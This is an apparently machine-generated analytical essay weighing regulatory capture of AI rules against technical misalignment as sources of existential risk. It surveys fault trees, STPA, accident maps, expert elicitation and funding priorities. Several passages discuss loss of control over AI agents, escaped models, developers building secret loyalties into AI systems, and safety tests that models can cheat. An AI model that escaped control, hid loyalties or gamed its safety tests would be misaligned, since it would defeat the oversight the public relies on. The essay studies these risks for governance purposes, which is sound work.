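The most important omission is that capture could lead to disaster even if the technology works. An AI system that does exactly what its owners want could help a company or government that had escaped oversight to hold on to power permanently. A permanent worldwide tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, and solving misalignment wouldn't prevent it and might even help the tyrant by providing perfectly obedient machines. If captured rules carry an extra 1% chance of this outcome, the total risk rises by about half a percentage point, and halving *a* would not reduce that increase.

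Permanent losses smaller than an existential catastrophe matter too. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, which summarises an essay by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, criticises the view that people who care about the long-term future should aim only to avoid existential catastrophe. In its example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the whole future by 5%. Someone who looked only at existential risk would choose the world government, even though the future would keep 95% of its potential value with it and 99% on average without it.

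An AI law that prevented misalignment by giving one company permanent control could fail in the same way. It would score well in the simple model because the model has no term for that harm. MacAskill and Assadi's argument depends on bad institutions being able to last, and past dictatorships haven't. They reply that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it can store copies of itself and check that its goals haven't changed.

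### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object to treating institutional weaknesses as things that only make other dangers worse. They divide the risk into three parts:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is where the two meet. For an earthquake, the hazard is the tremor, the vulnerability is the badly built houses, and the exposure is the decision to build them in an earthquake zone.

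For AI, the hazard might be a model with dangerous goals, and the vulnerability might be a captured rule that lets a company release it. The exposure would depend on how many power grids, banks and weapons systems the model can reach. Capture can also increase exposure, for example if companies persuade officials to connect a model to the power grid before anyone has tested the model properly.

Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise, which is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. A country may have no law requiring companies to report an escaped model. This is a vulnerability by omission, and it calls for a new law. Or the country may have an audit law that checks developers only against their own plans, which is a flawed action and calls for an amendment. Its officials may also knowingly keep a loophole open for a favoured company, and then redrafting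 the law won't help until somebody removes their reason for keeping it. Liu and colleagues come closest to discussing capture when they list perverse incentives and narrow bureaucratic interests among the flawed actions.

Liu and colleagues claim that a minor hazard can cause an existential catastrophe if society is vulnerable enough. Suppose an AI agent of modest ability damages an electricity network. If the operators have backups and warn one another, the result is a local blackout. But if a captured regulator has let every operator depend on the same model, the damage could spread much further. Liu and colleagues accept that a vulnerability still needs a trigger. If they are right, though, the risk isn't purely technical, because institutions help determine which failures become catastrophic.

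They also warn that a simple technical remedy can become symbolic. A government might fund AI alignment research, conclude that it has dealt with the problem, and leave its safety agency without inspectors.

The formula is more useful for finding neglected causes than for ranking them. It has no units, and its categories overlap, since AI appears in the chapter as a hazard, a vulnerability and a source of exposure. Liu and colleagues admit that it also works badly for hazards so large that no preparation would help. If a superintelligent AI could defeat any institution, good rules would help only before somebody built it.

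### Fault trees

Engineers have more exact ways to combine causes, such as the fault tree. An analyst puts the disaster at the top and works backwards to the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. The analyst can then find the smallest combinations of events that would cause the disaster and, if the probabilities are available, calculate how likely it is. The simple model is a very small fault tree, in which a technical failure AND a failure of the rules cause a catastrophe.

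American nuclear regulators published the first large study of this kind in 1975, on accidents at power stations. For AI, Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for an AI that improves itself, becomes far more intelligent than people, and causes a global catastrophe. It requires six conditions at once:

1. Such an AI is possible.
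2. Somebody builds the system that starts the process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Institutions appear in the tree in two ways. Review boards could stop dangerous projects or require containment, and a "misguided governing body" could interfere and make an AI's goals unsafe. Barrett and Baum note that review boards might misjudge a project or never hear of it, but the tree has no branch for a board influenced by the companies it reviews. An analyst could easily add one, but estimating its probability would be much harder. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities even for the technical branches because they considered many of them too uncertain.

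A common mistake in these calculations is to treat safety checks as independent when capture can make them fail together. Suppose a dangerous model has to get past the developer's tests, an outside auditor and a regulator, and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1%. But if capture has left the auditor and the regulator relying on the developer's tests, all three miss the same 10%. With an even chance of capture, the average is just over 5%, so an analyst who left capture out of the tree would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50, even with the right figure for each check.

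*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) criticises the habit of multiplying small failure probabilities together, especially when the manufacturer supplied them, because this gives a false sense of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent and that this is rarely justified. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45.

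Fault trees also need a fairly complete list of what can go wrong. Nuclear engineers can write such a list for a reactor, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can for a general-purpose AI system. An analyst who overlooks a danger in effect gives it a probability of zero, so the estimate of total risk may be too low.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a related diagram called a bow-tie, which puts a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In the paper's AI example, the critical event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. Safety tests are meant to prevent the causes from leading to that event, and internationally coordinated shutdown plans are meant to prevent the event from leading to a global catastrophe. Regulatory capture could weaken both kinds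 of safeguard, and a bow-tie shows this better than a single estimate for "regulation fails".

### Analysing who controls whom

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed, because the parts can interact in unexpected ways. Kroll and colleagues therefore think that safety depends on the whole system of people, companies, incentives and machines. They reject the question of how much risk comes "from AI" itself, particularly from inventions that don't exist yet. If they are right, comparing technical and institutional risk makes little sense. But a donor choosing between funding a researcher and funding a lawyer still has to weigh the two kinds of risk.

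The engineer Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst follows four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls whom, with the orders that go down and the information that comes back up.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, including the failure to act when necessary.
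4. Work out why a controller might make each of these mistakes.

The controller can be a piece of software, a manager or a regulator, so the analysis can include regulatory capture. The table applies the third and fourth steps to a hypothetical AI regulator.

| Unsafe action | How capture might cause it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't block a dangerous model | Lobbyists got the power to block removed from the law |
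| Requires a test that models can easily cheat | A developer proposed the test and nobody at the agency could check it |
| Acts too late | Companies won a longer deadline for reporting incidents |
| Stops monitoring a model too soon | The official in charge hopes to work for its developer |

A regulator can also do the wrong thing because it has the wrong information. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended the 737 MAX's flight-control software to regulators by citing the good record of a similar system in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An analyst using STPA would ask how the regulator could have learned about those differences without relying on Boeing.

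Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to losing control of AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using the example of an intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents. They believe the method can cover failures of governance and organisation, but they studied only a simple control arrangement and left out AI systems that improve themselves. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI at least as capable as people. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA to how an AI system is developed and run, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) includes regulation in the control structure.

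STPA can't rank capture against misalignment because it produces a list of possible failures without probabilities. It also requires the analyst to know who actually controls whom. An official chart will show the regulator supervising the company, but if the regulator is captured, the company has much of the control, and neither side is likely to include that in the chart.

### Accident maps

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's accident maps, or AcciMaps, work backwards from something that has already gone wrong. The analyst places each contributing decision at the level where it was made and draws arrows to show how decisions at one level affected another. *Designing System Reforms* lists the levels as government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Safety depends on decisions from the top reaching the people who do the work, and on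 news of problems travelling back up.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes Rasmussen's observation that people and organisations drift towards the limit of safe performance as they try to save effort and money. Oversight can decay in the same way, even without lobbying.

In March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's self-driving programme killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)). *Models and methods for collision analysis* maps the causes of this AI accident from the road up to the government. The safety driver looked up about half a second before the impact, and Uber's engineers had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking. Uber had originally planned to test in California, but the state revoked its cars' registrations in a dispute over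 permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state.

A fault tree for the car alone would probably have left out the governor. The accident map includes him, but it doesn't show whether Uber's influence led to his decision, and according to the study, he was probably hoping for economic growth. An accident map can therefore identify an institutional cause, but someone still has to apply Carpenter and Moss's test to decide whether it was capture.

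*Models and methods for collision analysis* compared eight ways of investigating accidents and preferred AcciMap overall. Only AcciMap and a method based on Leveson's work covered every level from equipment to government. But AcciMap has no standard categories, so two analysts may draw different maps of the same accident, and it doesn't show how a system drifted from safe to unsafe.

The method also needs an accident that has already happened, and nobody would survive an extinction to map it, so near misses are the best substitute. A map of the Medicare breach would run from the AI agent at the bottom to the missing legal deadline for reporting at the top. Maps of 50 such incidents would show how often weak rules contributed, although the causes of small incidents may differ from those of a catastrophe.

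### Asking experts

Because there is no record of AI catastrophes, the probabilities mostly have to come from expert judgement. Structured elicitation collects these judgements more carefully than informal questioning does. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Touzet and colleagues also recommend a varied panel and training in calibration, so that events an expert calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The analyst can then run thousands of simulations with values drawn from the experts' ranges to produce a range of results instead of one misleadingly exact figure.

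*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, applies this approach to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the analyst first uses historical data to estimate how often an attack happens, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it does. Experts then estimate how much an AI model with a given test score would change each of these estimates. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks.

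No test score measures capture, but experts could estimate c, r and s directly if they first agreed on what capture means. Averaging their estimates can also hide disagreement. If half the panel thinks r is 0.6 and the other half thinks it is 0.15, the average gain from removing capture is 1.375 points, a figure that neither half believes. It would be more useful to publish both estimates and ask what evidence would settle the question.

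Researchers also can't check the estimates against catastrophes that haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. For regulatory capture, experts could similarly forecast whether legislators will remove an audit requirement from a particular bill, and anyone could score the forecasts a year later. Good scores would show that the experts understand lobbying, but not that they know how much the audits would have reduced the risk of extinction.

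Industry can influence the estimates. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a low value for a would suit their employers. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants liked the idea of an international body modelled on the UN's climate panel, which combines many independent risk models. But the participants noted that governments that wanted low estimates of the danger had put pressure on the climate panel, and they expected AI developers to have similar reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

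Some researchers have tried using language models to simulate experts, which is cheaper than consulting real ones. This is circular, because the estimate of how dangerous AI is would come from the kind of system being assessed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that several imperfect models are better than one, and that models with very different totals can still be useful if they identify the same remedy as most helpful. They also see promise in checking whether the order of importance stays the same when the experts' inputs change. The simple model would fail this check because the order of its two changes reverses when r passes 0.7.

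### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Donors need to know what an extra dollar would achieve, which none of these methods measures directly. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, often score problems by three qualities. Importance is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources it has now; the fewer it has, the less it costs to double them. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has used this method to compare AI risks with other global problems.

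A rough estimate of benefit per dollar is importance times the share solved, divided by current spending. The table uses the simple model for importance. The spending and tractability figures are invented.

| Problem | Importance | Share solved by doubling spending | Current spending | Reduction per extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, r = 0.6 | 2.5 points | 10% | $50 million | 0.05 points |
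| Technical failure, r = 0.6 | 6.5 points | 5% | $500 million | 0.0065 points |
| Capture, r = 0.15 | 0.25 points | 10% | $50 million | 0.005 points |
| Technical failure, r = 0.15 | 8.75 points | 5% | $500 million | 0.00875 points |

If good rules work well, money spent on preventing capture does nearly eight times as much good as money spent on technical research, even though capture is the less important problem. If they work badly, technical research is the better choice. The importance scores also count the overlap between the two problems twice, so a donor who supports both causes will achieve less than the table suggests.

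Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to measure, at least roughly. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched paper titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences for different kinds of risk. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. None dealt with the loss of skills through relying on AI.

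A count like this can mislead if researchers publish outside the venues it covers. Most work on capture appears in law, economics and political science, so a search of AI conferences would make the topic look almost unstudied. Researchers may also ignore a problem because it is small or because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that industry influence over what academics study may be another reason for this neglect, though they say their explanations rest heavily on their own perception. If they are right, the same influence that causes capture also causes part of the neglect, and a donor who looked for neglected problems would be correcting some of the effect of industry money.

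Tractability scores are least reliable in politics, where one side's spending can cancel the other's. A group that spends $10 million defending an audit law may find that companies spend $20 million attacking it, whereas nobody pays to undo a discovery about how to test a model. Political results also tend to be all or nothing. If a bill fails by one vote, the campaign for it may have achieved almost nothing, even though the bill might have passed with slightly more money.

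## Where capture should rank: the competing positions

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether additional money should go to technical research or better institutions. Some critics think talk of extinction already benefits the industry, while people who distrust government see capture as a reason to want fewer rules.

### Technical problems first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and they don't know what goals it has picked up. A system much smarter than people would pursue those goals in situations nobody had tested. On this view, even an honest inspector is little use, because nobody can tell a safe model from a dangerous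 one.

80,000 Hours is less certain of disaster but has a similar order of priorities. It puts power-seeking AI first on its list of world problems because people may build very powerful systems before they have adequate ways to control them.

One objection is that an inspector who can't tell safe models from dangerous ones can still refuse them all. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence. Only governments could enforce one, and they would have to do so against some of the richest companies in the world. A single exemption for one developer could undo the whole ban, so someone who thinks alignment is hopeless for now has more reason to fear corrosive capture.

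People who put technical work first can reply that a ban only delays dangerous AI. Unless researchers solve alignment in the meantime, governments will have to keep the ban forever, even as computing power gets cheaper and more people become able to break it. This is a good argument for doing the research at some point, but it doesn't show that the next dollar should go to that research. The argument is also much weaker if alignment research speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

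### Institutions first

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever used it, and that this danger remains even if people keep control. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned model would refuse, but the cult could use another one. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

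Nielsen's example of alignment work speeding up AI development is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people would rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race between developers. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because customers want products that behave well. Nielsen expects the market to neglect work on stopping dangerous technologies from spreading, because no customer pays for it. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds up governance and defences elsewhere.

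Putting institutions first is risky because they may improve too slowly to matter. A regulator that would become excellent in ten years can't help if a misaligned system escapes next year. Nielsen admits that he doesn't know what to do instead of alignment research and sees no complete plan that would work. It is also hard to know how much alignment research sped up the AI race, because companies had strong reasons to make chatbots polite and might have found another way to do it.

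Nielsen replies that he isn't against alignment, but he objects when people confuse controlling an AI with being safe from it. He also thinks it would be foolish to assume that institutions will adapt in time, though he considers a more hopeful precedent. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and democracy instead.

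The table shows why neither kind of work is enough alone.

| | Developers can align AI | Developers can't align AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound institutions** | The public can decide how people use AI | A ban can keep people safe for as long as it holds |
| **Captured institutions** | AI obeys its owner, who may be beyond the law | A developer releases a dangerous system and nobody stops it |

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to lose everything to misaligned AI, however sound its institutions are, unless there is a ban. Nielsen is more worried about unsound institutions, and he doubts that today's are good enough even for aligned AI. How to rank alignment research against institutional reform depends largely on how bad aligned AI would be under unsound institutions, and on which kind of work is more likely to succeed.

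### Capture or concentrated power

Much of the case for putting institutions first concerns a broader risk than capture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work, institutions could slowly stop serving people without a coup or an escaped AI. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care what voters think. Lobbying by those companies might speed up this change, but the change could happen without any lobbying.

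*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. A person who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Obedient AI systems could replace them, and a developer could build in a secret loyalty to one person. An executive who did this wouldn't have to change any rule, so the coup itself wouldn't be regulatory capture. But if the company's lobbying had already blocked an audit that would have found the secret loyalty, capture would have helped the coup succeed.

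The remedies differ too. Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that people who worry about concentrated power disagree about its source. Some fear economic forces. Others fear a deliberate seizure of power, but disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is more likely to carry it out. A powerful AI regulator would help restrain the head of a company, but a president who controlled it could use it against opponents. Someone who mainly fears presidents may therefore want weaker agencies than someone who mainly fears companies.

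Nielsen comes closer to describing capture when he writes that AI companies "manufacture" the belief that alignment matters most. The companies employ more and more of the people who work on AI safety, and they tend to hire people whose interests and beliefs suit the market. If officials then adopted those beliefs and overlooked other remedies, this would be agenda-setting. But Nielsen presents this as his own opinion, and he acknowledges that the arguments for alignment came largely from people outside the companies, so the belief may suit the companies without their having created it.

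### Does the fear of extinction serve the industry?

Other critics think the study of existential risk is itself part of the problem. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies can use safety techniques to influence the law. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks tried to write software that got around copyright law. Yew and Judge add that a technique can change future law by making stricter rules seem unnecessary or premature.

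Their best example is testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to detect this. But when governments propose binding rules, developers say that the science of testing is still "nascent". Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that this was a reason not to write detailed rules too early, and OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Funding more research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific while binding rules are delayed.

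The two claims are more compatible than they sound. A test that catches 60% of dangerous models is well worth running, but it would be a mistake for a law to treat every model that passes as safe. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to fix particular tests in law, but a law could still reasonably require developers to run the best tests available and let outsiders check the results.

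Yew and Judge also point out that Britain's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its results, and suggest that government testers may end up reassuring the public about a private system. The institute's embarrassing 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 is a counterexample, and so is Anthropic's more recent call for compulsory outside tests. California's SB 53, however, mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans, which is close to what Yew and Judge feared. They claim only that a safety technique can work and still help a company avoid stricter rules.

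In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue more broadly that a focus on extinction suits AI companies because it never threatens their profits. If AI stays under control, the companies carry on as before, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. In their view, the focus also lets companies present themselves as responsible while they avoid answering for discrimination or the electricity they use.

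Müller and Spielkamp also think that people who study existential risk prefer dangers with short, simple causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could stop governments from cooperating, which could leave them unable to deal with a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI, though they accept that their claim of bias needs more research. If they are right, capture should rank higher even for people who care only about existential risk, because its route to disaster is equally indirect. But each added step makes a chain less likely. If each of the three steps has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a chance below 3%.

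### Who defines the risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) ask who decided what counts as an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach humanity's potential, which he understood partly as developing very advanced technology. Under that definition, a billion years of peaceful and fair life on Earth without much technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

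They trace this approach to a few rich donors and elite universities, and they think it discourages people from considering bans. If giving up advanced technology is a catastrophe, the natural remedy for dangerous AI is to build a safe version first. They note that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) recommended research on aligned AI over stopping or delaying AI, even though Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years. This advice suits AI companies, but it doesn't follow that they caused it, and many people who fear extinction, including Yudkowsky and Soares, now want a halt.

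Cremer and Kemp don't discuss regulatory capture, but one of their arguments affects its rank. They object to separating direct risks from mere risk factors and giving priority to the direct ones. They say nobody understands societies well enough to draw this line, and that even the story of how AI would kill everyone is incomplete. They would instead ask how much any process raises the overall chance of extinction. Capture would rank higher under that approach because people usually classify it as a risk factor.

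Cremer and Kemp's other proposal, to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, might lower capture's rank. A permanent tyranny that kept people alive would no longer count alongside extinction, so capture would lose one of its most direct routes to an existential catastrophe. They still take tyranny seriously, and warn that governments could use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. The danger of sudden nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

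They propose letting citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of researchers decide which risks are worth taking. This could make it harder for one industry or one group of donors to set the agenda, but the assemblies would still depend on experts, many of them from AI companies.

Ericson, Carli and colleagues go further in *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), describing AI policy as a whole as captured by capitalist interests. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act put growth and innovation above justice and collective welfare. This is a disagreement about what the public interest is, and voters may want growth, so the claim can't meet Carpenter and Moss's test without evidence that firms moved a particular policy.

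### Companies also fight rules about catastrophe

Many AI companies have opposed laws about catastrophic risk, which we wouldn't expect if talk of extinction were harmless to them. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises the government for following the industry's lead on AI safety, but it also describes how large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047 "with all their might". That bill dealt only with catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Müller and Spielkamp are therefore wrong that this kind of risk can't threaten a company's finances. Even if no catastrophe has happened, a law meant to prevent one can cost a company a lot by delaying a model or allowing large fines.

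Critics can answer that the companies like talk of catastrophe and dislike only the rules. This is plausible for some companies. The critics' case would be stronger if attention to catastrophe had reduced attention to other harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were shown headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms remained the greater concern.

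The experiments are good evidence about the public, but a legislator with one staff member for technology policy has less attention to divide. The European Union's Code of Practice is firmer on catastrophic risks than on fundamental rights, which is some sign of a trade-off. But company lobbying and the wording of the Act help explain that result, so it is hard to blame it entirely on people who worried about extinction.

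### Fear of capture as a reason for fewer rules

People who distrust regulation can accept everything critics say about AI companies and still oppose new safety rules, on the grounds that companies so good at bending rules will bend these too.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues a related point through invented scenes at an AI laboratory. In one, a manager orders a safety researcher to drop everything else to work on complying with a new law. In another, a regulator refuses, without explanation, to let researchers use computing power for a harmless experiment on how a model works. The essay compares such a law to the ethics boards that approve medical research, and points out that experts disagree about what AI safety requires. The damage in these scenes comes from clumsy bureaucracy and doesn't depend on any company influencing the regulator. Capture would add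 to the damage if large developers helped choose the useless requirements.

Whether the fear of capture should stop a new rule depends on how much harm the captured version would do. Suppose a good audit law would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a captured one would raise it by 0.2 points by making everyone less careful. With an even chance of capture, the law lowers the risk by 0.4 points on average. It is worth passing unless the chance of capture is above about 83%. If the captured law would raise the risk by a full point, that threshold falls to 50%.

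The risk of capture can therefore reasonably lower the priority of a new rule without making it a bad idea. In the first example, a campaigner should value the law at 0.4 points instead of 1, and might then decide that technical research is a better use of the money. But the same risk makes safeguards against capture more valuable. Cutting the chance of capture from 50% to 25% would raise the law's average benefit to 0.7 points.

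The main objection is that corrosive capture thrives without rules. The best reply is that a bad law is hard to repeal, whereas legislators who wait can still pass a better one. Waiting is sensible for dangers that give plenty of warning, but much riskier for a danger that might strike before the better law exists. The model by Laufer and colleagues supports a middle course of passing rules only if they are strong enough and bind developers as well as specialists.

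### How experts rank the risks

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts. In late 2025, the experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years under two scenarios, one in which companies and governments continued existing practices and one in which they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe.

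| Risk | Severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Misaligned AI did not rank in the top five, but the category of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned systems. The experts estimated a 9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment alone, even with precautions.

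These results support the view that institutions matter, since the centralisation of power and a race between developers both depend heavily on laws and incentives. But the order of the five risks means very little because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, and people may choose to study a risk because they already think it is serious. When all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and centralised power second with 23.5%.

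The study's threshold for a "catastrophe" is also far below an existential one. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that shut down banks for a week might qualify without putting anyone's survival at risk.

Regulatory capture isn't one of the 24 categories, and the closest is "governance failure", which covers rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI. Governance failure wasn't among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often named as their top concern, although they gave every category at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Capture could account for a large or a tiny part of the risk from governance failure, because a government can also fail through lack of money, skill or interest.

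*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), a companion project that compares American policy documents with the experts' concerns, uses the same category. To count as covering governance failure, a document must describe how an agency might fail or become ineffective, not just set one up. A similar test for capture would be easy to add and could show whether lawmakers had planned for it.

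The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with these risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers have weak incentives to be careful, because other people would suffer most of the harm and a cautious company would lose ground to its competitors. Capture makes this worse by giving developers influence over the bodies that are supposed to protect the public.

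### Where people and money go

80,000 Hours comes closest to ranking these problems for people choosing a career. By July 2026, it listed power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second, ahead of engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Gradual disempowerment was on a separate list of emerging priorities. Neither list had an entry for regulatory capture. Work on it could fit under power concentration, but an advocate of stricter audits might be trying to prevent an AI from escaping, which belongs under power-seeking AI.

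Staff counts have the same gap. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI, and only tens work on many other risks. In its problem list, 80,000 Hours calls the effort to prevent AI-enabled power grabs a completely new field with only a handful of people. Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on capture of AI rules. A count would have to include campaigners against corporate lobbying, ethics lawyers and some journalists, many of whom wouldn't say they work on AI safety.

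The available funding figures are old and mix the categories. Citing *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* from 2023, Müller and Spielkamp say that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. It has also funded policy work. Cremer and Kemp report that it had granted $196 million for work related to AI risks by the end of 2021, and that it gave $55 million to set up the Georgetown University centre that later sent officials to the White House. A policy centre can strengthen a government's expertise or give one donor's ideas more influence, and the totals don't show which.

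None of these rankings includes capture, so they don't show that experts or donors have compared it with misalignment and found it less important. It may be missing because it is a cause of other problems and fits badly on a list of harms. Few people work on concentrated power, which is a reason to look harder at institutional problems in general but doesn't show that capture in particular is neglected.

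### Disagreements about facts

The most important factual question is how hard alignment is. If ordinary engineering will solve it, the remaining danger comes mostly from whoever controls the aligned systems, and institutions deserve more effort. If it will take decades, institutions matter because they have to hold developers back in the meantime. Capture is least important in between, where a few more years of well-funded research would solve alignment and companies would adopt the results without being forced to.

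People also disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive. Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028. If the danger comes in 2027, protecting those audits from lobbyists won't help, and it would be better to defend rules already in force or persuade developers directly. But technical research also takes time, so a short timeline isn't necessarily a reason to prioritise it.

The order of priorities also depends on how much good rules would help, and in the simple model of catastrophe risk, changing that estimate can reverse the order. The experts in the Delphi study thought that pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, and from centralised power by about two-fifths. Those precautions included voluntary steps by companies as well as laws, and each expert may have imagined different ones. One participant called the centralisation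 of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to benefit from it.

Evidence could narrow all three disagreements. Researchers can measure whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and they will soon be able to compare Illinois, with its compulsory audits, to states without them. If auditors there regularly find dangers that developers missed, people who doubt regulation should become more willing to spend money defending it.

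### Disagreements about values

Other disagreements are about values, so studies of lobbying can't settle them, and they would remain even if everyone knew exactly what AI would do. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 2 points. Someone who thinks life under the dictatorship would be nearly worthless should reject the policy. Someone who thinks it would be half as good as a free future should consider the policy roughly an even trade. Someone who cares only about survival should accept it.

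Rankings also depend on how much weight people give to future generations. 80,000 Hours says that its ranking of problems depends on caring about all future people, prioritizing catastrophic risks, expecting AI to transform the world soon, and being willing to take long shots. Without these assumptions, problems such as factory farming and global health would rank higher relative to AI. But someone who cared only about people alive today could still rank AI near the top if they expected it to be transformative by 2030, because it might kill those people.

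A shorter view has a less obvious effect on where capture ranks. Most of capture's proven harms are ordinary ones, such as higher prices, pollution and unsafe products. A person who cares mainly about the present can therefore think capture is a serious problem without believing that AI could cause extinction. That person would probably want to protect the rules on discrimination and privacy first, while someone focused on extinction would start with the rules on testing frontier models. Both would benefit from a regulator that companies can't control, but they might disagree about what it should inspect first.
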